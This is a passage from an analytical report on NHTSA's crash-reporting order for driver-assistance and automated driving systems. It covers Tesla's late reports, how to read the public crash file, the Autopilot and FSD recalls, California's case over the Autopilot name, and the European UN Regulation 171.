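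The amendment also ended the requirement to report a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle had to be towed, which loses more information than the longer deadline does. In its request to keep collecting the reports, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA argues that minor "fender benders" seldom give it information it can act on. That is a reasonable argument for leaving out scrapes, but not crashes that leave a car undriveable. NHTSA justifies the stricter rule for automated systems by pointing out that they do all the driving. But a software error can also send a Level 2 car off the road, and that crash will now be missing from the file if no air bag deploys and nobody is hurt.

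NHTSA estimates that the changes cut the time companies spend on reporting by 39%, from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. It puts the remaining labor cost at about $2.4 million a year for the whole industry, or around $250 per report. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, and others questioned the agency's estimates. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be small for an industry of this size.

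### Objections to the order

NHTSA received 14 comments when it proposed to renew the collection in March 2026. Most were supportive but asked for changes, and the agency made none of them.

Some commenters thought the order covered too much. Marsh (2026), chief executive of a company called Robo Shepherd, writes in *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* that "crash" is a loaded term and that the definition includes events manufacturers cannot influence. NHTSA answered that it wanted a broad, objective definition so that companies would not have to judge what counts. This seems the right choice for collecting reports, since companies would have an obvious interest in judging narrowly, but it means that a report is not evidence of fault.

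Another commenter wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order altogether. The agency refused, saying that the Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations. It also refused to add near misses, because that would increase the reporting burden. It refused to add total mileage because it does not intend the order to produce comparisons between companies.

Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension 5-4-2026* (2026) makes the most serious criticism, that a company can avoid reporting crashes by not collecting data on them. Its example is Ford, which learned of the fatal BlueCruise crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of the one in Philadelphia a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted it. Ford had programs that collected data from its cars to evaluate how the system performed, but it had not designed them to send data about crashes.

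Consumer Reports wants a company's duty to report to depend on what it is technically able to find out. NHTSA responded that notice of a crash can already come from any source, not just telemetry. That is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a company that doesn't receive crash data has nothing to report until someone else tells it about the crash. The present rule also makes companies with good telemetry look worse, because they find out about more of their crashes.

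### How long the order lasts, and what happens if a company breaks it

The reporting duty runs for three years from April 24, 2025, so it will end in April 2028 unless NHTSA extends it. The agency plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

The order also needs a separate approval from the White House budget office, as US agencies do whenever they collect information like this. The previous approval was granted on March 6, 2023, for three years. NHTSA published its first notice about renewing it on March 4, 2026, two days before it was due to expire, and by May was asking for a "reinstatement". The law doesn't require anyone to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval number. A company could perhaps have used the gap as an excuse not to report, but NHTSA's public files continued to at least mid-May.

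A company faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation of the order, with a maximum of $139,356,994 for a series of related violations. NHTSA quoted the same amounts in September 2026 in its *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026), about the certification of Tesla's Cybercab. NHTSA can also ask the Department of Justice to sue a company that does not respond.

The maximum penalty equals about 5,000 days of the daily penalty. A single late report would take over 13 years to reach it, so only the daily amount matters in practice, but a company with a hundred late reports could reach it after 50 days.

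### The inquiry into Tesla's late reports

On August 19, 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry, AQ25002, into whether Tesla had been reporting crashes on time (NHTSA, *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers*, 2025). It made the inquiry public two days later (Shepardson, *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems*, 2025). Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. It should have reported most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them.

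According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla said that a problem with its data collection, since fixed, had made the reports late. Tesla sent many of them in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. One would expect this pattern if a company found old data and worked through it, but it doesn't show when Tesla should have noticed the problem.

On September 25, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of 123 suspect reports in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). By then, Tesla had filed more than 2,300 Level 2 reports, so roughly one in 19 was on the list. Seven of the listed reports have consecutive numbers, from 7393 to 7399, so Tesla may have filed them together.

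The agency's key question to Tesla was when it first received notice of each crash, because a report that arrives six months after a crash is not necessarily late. If a faulty part stopped the car from sending its data, Tesla may have learned of the crash only when someone complained. If the data reached Tesla's servers but a broken search failed to find them, Tesla has a much weaker case that its report was on time, since the order counts information received in any form as notice. NHTSA asked about both possibilities, including outages in Tesla's database software and communication faults in the cars.

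For some of the reports, Tesla gave its source as an "Internal Data Process Review". For others, it gave sources such as an employee telling a colleague, an emailed request for data, or the NTSB. NHTSA wanted to know what these meant. If Tesla learned of a crash from federal investigators or its own staff, its automatic system had presumably missed the crash, or nobody had acted on the system's result.

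In its September letter, NHTSA said it had information alleging that Tesla had not reported some crashes described in consumer claims, and asked for a list of every such crash since August 2021. On October 10, it replaced that letter with a revised version, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), and moved the deadline from November 6 to November 21. In the new letter, NHTSA drops the request for the list and instead asks how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits whose allegations Tesla's own data do not support. It also asks why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. Tesla blamed that crash on a drunk driver, according to a headline in *The Independent*.

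The revised question addresses an ambiguity. The order plainly requires a company to report based on an unverified allegation that a crash happened or that someone was hurt. It is less explicit about an unverified allegation that the system was engaged. Suppose a driver says Autopilot was on, but Tesla's logs indicate it was off for the five minutes before the crash. Tesla could argue that the crash falls outside the order. But if companies could always rely on their own logs, NHTSA would never hear of the cases where the logs are wrong, and outsiders would have no way to check. Reporting the crash and recording the disagreement would be safer.

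Tesla's answers do not appear to be public. Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) listed the inquiry as open in late April 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result since. If the agency treated all 123 reports as one series of violations and sought the maximum penalty for each day of delay, an average delay of about six weeks would reach the $139 million limit. NHTSA hasn't said it intends to do so.

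Because of the reporting delays, the most recent months usually show too few crashes, and a batch of late reports can raise a year's count months after the year ended. It is sensible to treat roughly the last half-year of the file as provisional.

### Reading the public file

NHTSA publishes three spreadsheets for crashes reported since June 16, 2025: one for automated systems, one for Level 2 systems and one for reports that do not identify the type of system. An archive holds the older reports. Each row is one version of one company's report, so the number of rows is not the number of crashes.

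#### Duplicates and updates

NHTSA gives each report an ID. An updated report keeps its ID but gets a new version number. If two companies report the same crash, their reports have different IDs, and NHTSA tries to link them with a Same Incident ID.

For example, a carmaker might report a crash and later update the report because an injured person has died. A software supplier might also report the crash because it has different information. The file would then contain three rows for one crash, and someone who added up the rows marked as fatal could count the death twice. Keeping only the latest version of each report and then counting each Same Incident ID once avoids this.

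This doesn't catch everything because, according to NHTSA, the Same Incident ID can be missing or wrong if the vehicle identification number is missing or wrong. The file also leaves out the last six digits of that number, so outsiders can't easily correct the link. Companies have sometimes put Level 2 crashes in the category for automated systems, or the reverse, which is a reason to search all three files for a particular crash.

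#### Engagement

Under the order's definition, a system counts as engaged if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Tesla gave the status in the Florida freeway crash as "Verified Engaged", but that doesn't establish that the software was driving at the moment of impact. At 70 mph, a car travels 3,080 feet in 30 seconds, so the driver could have switched the system off more than half a mile before the crash and driven by hand from there.

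NHTSA keeps the 30-second period because drivers need time to take back control and can be mistaken about whether the system is on. For example, some drivers accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering and then drifted out of their lane. A shorter period would miss some crashes that the automation helped to cause, but the current one also includes some that were unrelated to the automation. A record of the exact second the system switched off would solve this problem, and companies with good telemetry could often supply one.

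#### Speed and severity

The speed in a report can rule out some explanations. A speed of zero, as in the two freeway crashes, means the Tesla was not driving into anything, but it doesn't show why the car had stopped. A high speed may be due to the software or to the driver pressing the accelerator.

A mistaken speed can also stay in the file. Companies must update a five-day report if they receive important new information about certain fields, which include engagement, injuries and the car's movement before the crash, but not speed. The order tells companies to contact NHTSA if they find an error, but a company that later obtains a better estimate of speed has no clear duty to file an update for that alone.

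Injuries are on the list, so a company that learns of a later death must update its report. But NHTSA says companies don't have to seek more details after the first report, so a person who dies in hospital three weeks after the crash may still be recorded as injured.

#### Missing data

A field is often empty or marked "unknown" because the company lacked the information when it filed the report. Makers without Tesla's telemetry may learn of a crash only from a customer, who may not mention that the system was on. The company also has only five days to file the first report, so it may file before any investigation.

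This helps explain why most of the crashes in the Level 2 file involve Teslas. According to heise's *US authority investigates*, Tesla accounted for 2,308 of just over 2,600 reported crashes by August 2025, or nearly 90%. It also had the largest fleet, and probably more of its drivers use the system, and for more of their driving. We can learn almost nothing from that share about whether a Tesla is more likely to crash than a Ford or a Cadillac.

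The number of reports has also risen sharply. NHTSA expects 3,704 Level 2 reports a year and says this is consistent with what it has received under the amended order. If so, companies are now filing more Level 2 reports in one year than they did in the first four years combined, although the reporting criteria are narrower. The rise in FSD mileage and Tesla's repair of its data collection could each explain much of the increase, so it doesn't show that the systems have become more dangerous.

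### The three confidential fields

A company may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the name and version of the automation feature, whether the car was within its operating domain, and the narrative description of the crash. NHTSA regards the rest of the form as the kind of information that is widely available in police reports and its own databases.

A company ticks a box to hide the first two fields. In the narrative, it must bracket the specific words it considers confidential, and the rest stays public. It must also send NHTSA a letter and a signed certificate to support the request. The agency tells companies to keep their requests narrow and says that asking for confidentiality does not guarantee it. But in practice, NHTSA withholds the information until its chief counsel rules on the request, so a company can keep a narrative out of public view until then.

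Electrek found that Tesla withholds key fields in nearly all of its reports. A company may have good reason to hide details that a competitor could learn from, such as how the software classified an object. A sentence saying that the car passed a stop sign has less obvious commercial value. Consumer Reports argues that a description of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA replies that federal law limits what it can release and that it will continue to review what companies have marked confidential. Readers can learn much more about some driverless-taxi crashes because the companies left the narratives unredacted.

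Outsiders often can't tell Autopilot from FSD, mainly because the version field is hidden. Both are Level 2 systems, so they appear in the same file with the same engagement status. The distinction matters because FSD is supposed to stop at red lights and stop signs, while basic Autopilot leaves that to the driver.

The location sometimes helps show whether the car was using Autopilot or FSD. If the car was turning left at a city junction, FSD is more likely, because Autopilot doesn't make such turns. But the driver could have switched off Autopilot 20 seconds earlier and made the turn by hand. A city street doesn't rule out Autopilot either, since the car in *Benavides* was on Autopilot when it ran through an intersection in Key Largo.

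Similarly, a company may enter "Unknown, see Narrative" in the field for the type of system. If it has also withheld the narrative, the reader can't learn the type from the report. NHTSA leaves these reports out of its charts.

NHTSA sometimes reveals part of what a company has withheld. When it opened its investigation of traffic violations, it listed the ID numbers of the company reports it relied on. Anyone can find those reports in the public file and infer that the blacked-out narratives probably describe a traffic violation, such as running a red light or driving in the wrong lane.

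### The Buena Vista entry

The fatal stop-sign crash in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, shows how much a reader can learn from the published reports. It happened on July 6, 2025, three weeks after the amended order took effect, so it falls under the current rules. The table lists what a reader can establish from each field and what remains uncertain.

| Field | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
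|---|---|---|
| Company and model | Tesla filed a report on a Model 3 | Which software the car was running |
| Date and place | The crash was in Buena Vista in July 2025 | The day, which NHTSA removes |
| Engagement | A Level 2 system was on, or someone tried to turn it on, in the 30 seconds before the crash or during it | Whether it was on at the stop sign |
| Severity | The crash was serious enough for the five-day deadline | Who or what was to blame |
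| Speed and movement | How the car was moving before the crash | Whether the driver or the software chose the speed |
| Feature version | Autopilot or FSD, if Tesla discloses it | Tesla withholds this in nearly all its reports |
| Operating domain | Whether the car was where the feature is meant to work, if disclosed | Tesla usually withholds this too |
| Narrative | Tesla's account, if disclosed | What the software detected, unless Tesla chose to include it |

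The entry alone shows that a Tesla was in a fatal crash in Buena Vista and that driver assistance was on at some point shortly before or during the crash. The detail that the car failed to stop at the sign comes from the New Jersey State Police, who probably didn't know, when they described the crash, whether driver assistance had been on.

Together, the two sources support the stronger statement that a Tesla with a Level 2 system recently or currently engaged passed a stop sign and killed the driver of another car. They still don't establish that the software made an error. If the car was on FSD and the driver did nothing, the software failed at something it is supposed to do. If it was on Autopilot, the car may have done what Tesla designed it to do, and the driver should have braked. The driver could also have taken over before the junction. A car doing 45 mph covers nearly 2,000 feet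 in 30 seconds, which on a rural road may be most of the distance from the previous junction.

Because the version field is missing, we can't tell whether to count this crash as a possible FSD error or as a case of a driver relying on Autopilot for something it doesn't do. To be certain, we would need the version, the time the system last switched on or off, and a record of pedal use. The file gives dates only by month, so outsiders usually can't tell whether Tesla reported within five days of receiving notice.

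### Matching entries to the news

NHTSA removes names and exact dates from the file, so journalists matched the Buena Vista entry to the police account by comparing the file with local news. The file still gives the month, city and model, and a local news story usually does too. For the Florida freeway crash, Electrek also had the time of day. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) focuses on the fatal cases.

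A match's reliability depends mainly on the size of the place. If Tesla still files about 90% of the Level 2 reports that NHTSA expects, it files around 275 a month. If these were spread evenly across the US population of roughly 340 million, there would be one report a month for every 1.2 million people. In a town of 10,000, the chance of a second Tesla report in the same month is less than 1%, and the chance of a second fatal one is far smaller. A match like Buena Vista is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence.

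In a city of two million people, one would expect one or two Tesla reports every month by chance, and more in places where Teslas are popular. A journalist who has only the city, month and model could easily pick the wrong report. There are considerably fewer possible matches if the journalist also knows the time of day, or that the crash involved a death or an unusual model year.

Correctly matching a report to a news story adds the system's engagement status to the public account of the crash, but it doesn't reveal anything in the report's hidden fields. The method also finds mostly fatal or spectacular crashes, because local news seldom covers less serious ones. If nobody can find an entry for a well-publicized crash, the system may have been off, or the company may have filed late, entered a neighboring town as the location, or been unaware of the crash.

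### Looking for patterns

Researchers can also look for patterns across thousands of records at once. One common method is clustering, in which a program compares the records field by field and groups similar ones. It might put night-time highway crashes into stopped vehicles in one group, for example, and daytime collisions at city junctions in another. Clustering works without the narratives, which is useful because so many are missing from the file.

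A cluster can be a useful lead. NHTSA analysts spend about 15 minutes on most reports, so they could miss a pattern that is visible only when 40 similar crashes are compared. If many cars in one cluster had hit stationary vehicles without slowing down, the agency would know which logs to request.

The conditions in a large cluster of crashes aren't necessarily dangerous. If most Level 2 crashes happened on dry highways in daylight, the most likely reason would be that people mostly use the systems in those conditions. To find out whether rain or darkness raises the risk, researchers would need to know how far the cars drove in each, but companies do not report mileage under the order.

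The program may also group records by how companies report instead of how cars crash. Tesla's reports tend to have detailed data and a blacked-out narrative, while a maker without telemetry may leave the speed blank. If the program treats "unknown" as an ordinary value, it could put these reports in separate groups that look like two types of crash. Mixing reports from before and after June 2025 would create another false difference, because tow-aways involving Level 2 cars are missing from the later data.

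Researchers can check for some of this by repeating the analysis with Tesla's reports alone, or with only the crashes that were reportable under both versions of the order, and seeing whether the same groups appear. They can also split the records randomly in half and cluster each half separately. A group that appears in only one half is probably noise. If a group appears in all of these checks, it is worth asking the company for the video, since the public fields can't show whether the cars in the group made the same mistake.

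## From reports to an investigation and a recall

When a group of similar crashes looks worth following up, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation can demand the video and logs from the carmaker. The office had just over 90 staff in 2020 to cover every car, truck, tire and child seat sold in the United States, so it has to choose which leads to follow.

### The stages

NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes how the office chooses what to investigate. Staff read owner complaints every day, along with manufacturers' reports, news stories and lawsuits, and look for signs of a common fault. In 2019 the office received 75,267 complaints, found that 32,482 needed a closer look, and opened 37 investigations. No set number of complaints triggers an investigation, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*.

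Investigators rank possible defects on a grid that combines how often a fault occurs, how badly it could hurt someone, and whether a typical driver would notice it. In NHTSA's generic example, a fault that can kill and gives no warning sign reaches the top rating at the second-lowest of five frequency levels. If there is a warning light or a noticeable change in how the car handles, the same fault reaches the top rating only at the fourth level. It isn't obvious where a Level 2 system's driving errors belong on this grid, because a driver can see that the car isn't slowing for a red light, but perhaps only two seconds before it is too late to stop.

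Anyone can also petition NHTSA to investigate, even with little evidence. The petition about Tesla taxis in school zones came with three video links, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026).

A formal investigation normally starts with a preliminary evaluation. The investigator sends the maker a letter, called an information request, asking for data, documents and an account of each known incident. The maker has seven weeks to answer, according to an undated set of NHTSA slides. If the office needs tests or more data after that, it upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, in which it can also question rival makers and test cars at its own research center.

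If the evidence suggests a safety defect and the maker hasn't acted, a panel of NHTSA experts may review the case before the office director sends a letter requesting a recall. If the maker still refuses, an associate administrator makes an initial decision, NHTSA holds a public meeting, and the head of the agency makes the final decision and can order a recall. The Department of Justice can also go to court to force one. Cases rarely get that far; makers carried out 966 recalls in 2019, mostly without a formal investigation.

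| Stage | What it takes | Who decides | Target time | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Reports that suggest a common fault | Defects office staff | None given | Owner complaints, without names |
| Petition | A request from anyone, with reasons | NHTSA grants or denies it | 4 months | The petition and the decision |
| Preliminary evaluation | Enough evidence to question the maker | Defects office | 8 months | Opening and closing summaries, NHTSA's letters, redacted answers |
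| Engineering analysis | Questions that need tests or more data | Defects office | 18 months | The same |
| Recall | A defect that poses an unreasonable risk | Usually the maker, though NHTSA can order it | Maker must file within 5 working days of when it knew, or should have known, of the defect | The maker's report, the letter to owners, counts of repaired cars |
| Recall query | Signs that the remedy falls short | Defects office | 8 months | Opening and closing summaries, NHTSA's letters, redacted answers |

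Cases often take longer than their target times. In 2023, DOT OIG, the Department of Transportation's internal auditor, found that the office had missed its goals for all five types of investigation the auditor examined, and that NHTSA was late in posting documents. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the phantom-braking evaluation took about four years. The first investigation of poor visibility took 17 months. In March 2023, someone petitioned for a recall of every Tesla built since 2013, arguing that the controls made drivers more likely to press the wrong pedal. NHTSA (2026) denied the petition three years later.

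Makers cause some of the delay, as Tesla did when it asked for more time in PE25012, the investigation of traffic violations.

### When a risk is unreasonable

A maker must recall a car if a defect creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury if a crash happens. The law sets no numerical threshold for "unreasonable", but investigators can usually judge an ordinary part without one. If a steering column can snap, the driver can do nothing about it, so the main question is how often it happens. A Level 2 system is harder to judge because the maker tells drivers to watch it and correct its mistakes.

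When a car with a Level 2 system misses a red light and crashes, its maker can argue that the manual warned of this failure and that the crash happened because the driver didn't brake. If we accepted this argument without limits, no driving error by a Level 2 system could be a defect, however common it was. But if every error that a driver has to correct were a defect, makers would have to recall every Level 2 system on sale.

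A sensible test has to account for whether ordinary drivers, who sometimes lapse, will catch the error in time. US law allows for this. In 1975, a federal appeals court held that failures caused by misuse can count towards a defect if the maker could reasonably have foreseen the misuse. The case concerned General Motors truck wheels that broke when owners overloaded their trucks. NHTSA reasoned similarly about Autopilot. Its *ODI Resume* (2024) counts at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" played an apparent role.

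The test still requires knowing how often drivers fail to catch a given error, which is hard to find out. Only the maker has data on the drivers who braked in time. No court appears to have ruled on how the test applies to a Level 2 system, and a ruling may not come soon, because makers usually agree to a recall before NHTSA makes a formal decision.

### The Autopilot recall

In 2016, a driver died in Williston, Florida, when his Tesla Model S drove under a tractor-trailer crossing the road. NHTSA investigated and closed the case without seeking a recall, though it criticized how Tesla marketed Autopilot, according to AgriNews (2023). In the following years, more Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles, and some drivers found they could easily fool the sensor that checked for hands on the wheel.

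NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of the emergency-scene crashes in August 2021. The evaluation covered about 765,000 cars (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026). On June 8, 2022, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA22002, in which it reviewed 956 crashes. The file list from NHTSA (2024) includes information requests to Tesla dated August 2022 and July 2023.

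On October 16, 2023, NHTSA began meeting with Tesla about the agency's concerns. On December 12, Tesla filed a recall for all 2,031,220 US cars with Autopilot. In the filing, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the remedy, a software update in five parts. The last column lists the limits of each part.

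| Problem | Change | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers turned off the steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on | An option to start both with a single pull of the stalk. Turning the wheel then cancels both, and the car slows down | Off by default on cars already sold. Drivers can reverse it, even while driving |
| Drivers could use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs | Doesn't confine Autopilot to highways |
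| Drivers stopped paying attention just after switching it on | Closer monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed how sensitive this was |
| Drivers stayed inattentive | A one-week suspension after Autopilot has shut itself off three or five times, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera | Acts only after repeated lapses |
| Drivers could miss the alerts | Larger text, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

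Optional remedies can miss the drivers who need them most. The first part of the remedy would probably be most useful to drivers who don't know that turning the wheel leaves the cruise control running, but they have no particular reason to look for the setting in a menu.

### Whether the remedy worked

On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed EA22002 and opened a recall query, RQ24009. It had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In nine, the car hit something in its path. In six, the car lost grip on a slippery road, and in five, the driver had apparently switched off the automated steering by accident.

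The 20 crashes came in a little over four months, or about five a month. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these three types, or about 18 a month. These counts suggest a fall of roughly 70%, but the real fall may have been much smaller, or there may have been none, because the update reached cars gradually, NHTSA called its count preliminary, and Tesla was later found to have filed many crash reports months late. The loss-of-grip crashes are also weak evidence against the remedy, because none of its five parts dealt directly with slippery roads.

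NHTSA's own tests gave clearer results. With the cabin camera covered, its engineers found no difference in when warnings began between cars with and without the update. This mattered because drivers can easily evade the new monitoring by covering the camera.

In a letter of May 6, 2024, the agency asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy, and for counts of warnings and suspensions. It also asked whether Tesla had tested the changes on human participants and whether it had predicted what percentage of crashes they would prevent. Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to get away with "the least possible remedy". Tesla didn't agree that there was a defect to fix, so a minimal remedy would not be surprising.

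By January 2026, Tesla had installed the update in 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is a very high rate for a recall, but it does not measure whether drivers now pay more attention. NHTSA's own target was to finish the recall query around the end of 2024. The agency does not appear to have published a result, and Digital Trends listed none in October 2026.

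### The FSD Beta recall

Tesla had recalled FSD Beta in February 2023, ten months before the Autopilot recall, for different reasons. The FSD Beta recall covered 362,758 cars and listed specific software errors. A car could roll through a stop sign, go straight from a turn-only lane, enter an intersection on a yellow light without due caution, or respond poorly to a change in the speed limit. NHTSA had asked for the recall in January. Tesla again disagreed with the agency's analysis, but it filed the recall within weeks and fixed the cars with a software update.

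Tesla had deliberately programmed one of these behaviors into FSD Beta, which rolled slowly through some all-way stops when no other traffic was near, as many human drivers do. Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in early 2022 to remove the feature.

The two kinds of recall need different evidence that the fix works. An engineer can check the FSD Beta fix by driving a car up to a stop sign a few hundred times and recording whether it stops. Checking the Autopilot fix means finding out whether ordinary people supervise better, which takes many drivers and probably months of normal use. This is one reason the FSD Beta recall took weeks and the Autopilot recall took over two years.

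But a fix to a specific behavior may not last. In 2025, NHTSA's list of violations in PE25012 again included cars that went straight from turn-only lanes. By then Tesla had replaced much of FSD's hand-written driving code with a neural network, so the 2023 fix may no longer have been in the cars. The public evidence doesn't show whether the old error came back, never fully went away, or now has a different cause. The difference matters for recalls because the 2023 remedy applied to the earlier software.

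### Software updates as remedies

Tesla's best argument for fast updates is that they reduce the time people spend driving with a known fault. A preliminary evaluation has a target length of eight months, in which the FSD fleet would cover about 7 billion miles at its April 2026 pace. If Tesla had to wait for NHTSA's verdict before correcting an error, people would drive all those miles with the error uncorrected. Owners also don't have to visit a dealer, which many never do for a conventional recall. Even so, some cars take a long time to update. By mid-2024, about 114,000 cars still lacked the Autopilot remedy, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025).

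A case about power steering supports Tesla's argument. Excess voltage could damage a circuit board in some 2023 Model 3 and Model Y cars, leaving the driver to steer without assistance. NHTSA opened an investigation in July 2023, according to The EV Report. 界面新闻's *美国监管部门关闭针对特斯拉Model 3及Model Y转向失控调查* (2026) reports that Tesla began sending out a software fix that October but did not file a recall until February 2025. Complaints fell after the update, and NHTSA closed the case in June 2026. If Tesla had held back the fix until it filed the recall, drivers would have waited another 16 months.

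The case also shows why NHTSA wants makers to file recalls for safety defects they fix with software updates. If a maker doesn't call an update a recall, it can send it out without writing to owners, describing the defect publicly, or saying how many cars have it. In October 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall when it sent out an update to help Autopilot detect emergency lights at night. The agency held that a maker must file a recall even when it fixes a safety defect over the air. It raised the issue again in the Autopilot recall query, because Tesla had released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes without including them in the recall.

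But a software update doesn't always lead to a recall. NHTSA investigated a Tesla feature that lets owners summon their cars across a parking lot by phone, and found that cars using it had hit parked cars, gates and garage doors at low speed, with no reported injuries. Tesla improved the software several times, and in April 2026 the agency closed the case without a recall, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. That seems reasonable for such minor damage, but NHTSA added that it had not ruled out a defect.

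Frequent software updates make it harder for investigators to test the version a car was running when it crashed. Suppose a car crashes in March and NHTSA opens an evaluation in June. By the time Tesla answers the first letter in August, the fleet may have received several new versions. NHTSA can buy a Tesla and test it, but the car will run the August software. To test the earlier version, NHTSA needs either a car that hasn't been updated or Tesla to reinstall the old software.

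The remedy may also change after NHTSA has tested it. Tesla altered the sensitivity of the Autopilot attention checks after releasing them, so tests in January and April could have measured different versions. Neural networks make this problem worse because training a network to handle one situation better can change how it behaves in others.

Tesla could answer part of the question by running the recorded camera data from a crash through both the old and the new software to see whether the new version detects what the old one missed. Outsiders would have to trust Tesla's result unless NHTSA could repeat the test, which would require Tesla to keep every version it releases and the raw data from serious crashes. A replay also can't show what a driver would have done after an earlier warning, which is the main question in EA26002, the investigation of poor visibility.

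### What the NTSB can do

The NTSB investigates a small number of crashes, determines the probable cause of each, and recommends changes to companies and regulators. It can't order a recall, and carmakers are free to ignore its recommendations. It also doesn't have to decide whether a risk is unreasonable. It can conclude that a design contributed to a crash even if the driver was mostly to blame, as it did with one of the BlueCruise crashes.

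The Williston crash shows the difference, because both agencies investigated it. NHTSA closed its case in January 2017 without a recall. That September, the NTSB concluded that Autopilot's design had let the driver go too long without paying attention. It recommended that Tesla and five other makers restrict their systems to the roads they were designed for and find better ways to check that drivers were engaged. The other five replied, but Tesla still had not by early 2020, when the NTSB publicly complained.

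The Autopilot recall of December 2023 addressed much the same two weaknesses more than six years later, and only partly adopted the first recommendation. NHTSA's later crash review also supports the view the NTSB reached in 2017 with much less evidence, though the recall doesn't prove that view was right. The NTSB tends to publish far more about each crash than NHTSA does. By law, plaintiffs who sue for damages can't use the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence.

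### California's case against the name

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, used advertising law to accuse Tesla of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". The DMV argued that the cars could not drive themselves when Tesla ran the advertisements and still could not, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*. The DMV did not have to show that the software had a defect or that the terms had caused a crash.

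After a five-day hearing in 2025, an administrative law judge sided with the DMV. The judge described Tesla's naming as part of "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers (Electrek, 2026). The judge proposed 30-day suspensions of Tesla's licenses to make and to sell cars.

On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalties, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or have its dealer license suspended for 30 days. In February 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had complied, so neither suspension took effect. Tesla now adds "supervised" when it refers to Full Self-Driving and has stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in California, according to AP's *California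 regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026).

NHTSA had made a similar criticism when it closed EA22002, saying that the name "Autopilot" suggested the driver was not in control and that rival makers preferred words such as "assist" and "team". The recall still changed only the software. The name changed as a result of California's case, which did not affect the software. A clearer name could make new buyers more careful, but existing owners had seen the old one for years. Nobody appears to have measured whether the new wording affects how closely drivers watch the road.

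## Reporting rules in Europe and China

NHTSA had to base its case against Autopilot on crashes, because Tesla had already sold about two million cars with the system. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks them afterwards. In the European Union, a national authority must confirm that a model meets the rules before the maker can sell it, a step called type approval. The authority therefore sees design documents and test results that NHTSA would have to demand in an investigation, and it can keep the car off the road.

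### UN Regulation No. 171

The European rules for Level 2 systems are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from UNECE, the United Nations commission whose vehicle rules the EU applies. The regulation took effect on September 22, 2024. Later amendments loosen some of its requirements on holding the wheel, so the figures here, which come from the original text, may not all apply to a new model.

To win approval, a maker must pass tests on a track and on public roads, as well as an audit of its safety documents. It must list the conditions its system can't handle and, if the system can't detect one of them, explain why that is safe. Under this rule, Tesla would have had to explain how its cameras recognize fog and glare before selling a car, whereas NHTSA was still asking for that explanation in July 2026.

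A system "shall" notify the driver once it detects that it is outside its limits, but it only has to "aim to" detect this. A car that drove into a fog bank without recognizing it would therefore not automatically break the rule, even though failing to detect the fog is more dangerous than detecting it and not notifying the driver.

The requirements on driver attention are more exact. Above 10 km/h, the car must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds with no hands on it, or ten if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road. If the driver looks away for five seconds, the car must give a warning, then a stronger one three seconds later. Within another five seconds, it must prompt the driver to take control. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must begin a safe stop within ten seconds of the first stronger warning.

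A driver who looks away and never looks back can therefore travel for 18 seconds, or 650 meters at 130 km/h, before the car begins to stop.

Ford's monitor in the BlueCruise crashes also let drivers look away for five seconds and reset when they looked back for 0.2 seconds, the regulation's minimum. But the regulation also requires makers to deal with repeated short glances away from the road, which Ford's monitor missed in San Antonio. The regulation doesn't specify how, so the authority has to judge whether a maker's method is good enough.

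A system that can change lanes must also be able to move toward a slower or emergency lane when it stops on a highway for an unresponsive driver, if the move is possible and safe. This requirement is relevant to the Interstate 4 crash, in which a Tesla stopped in the center lane.

### What makers must report in Europe

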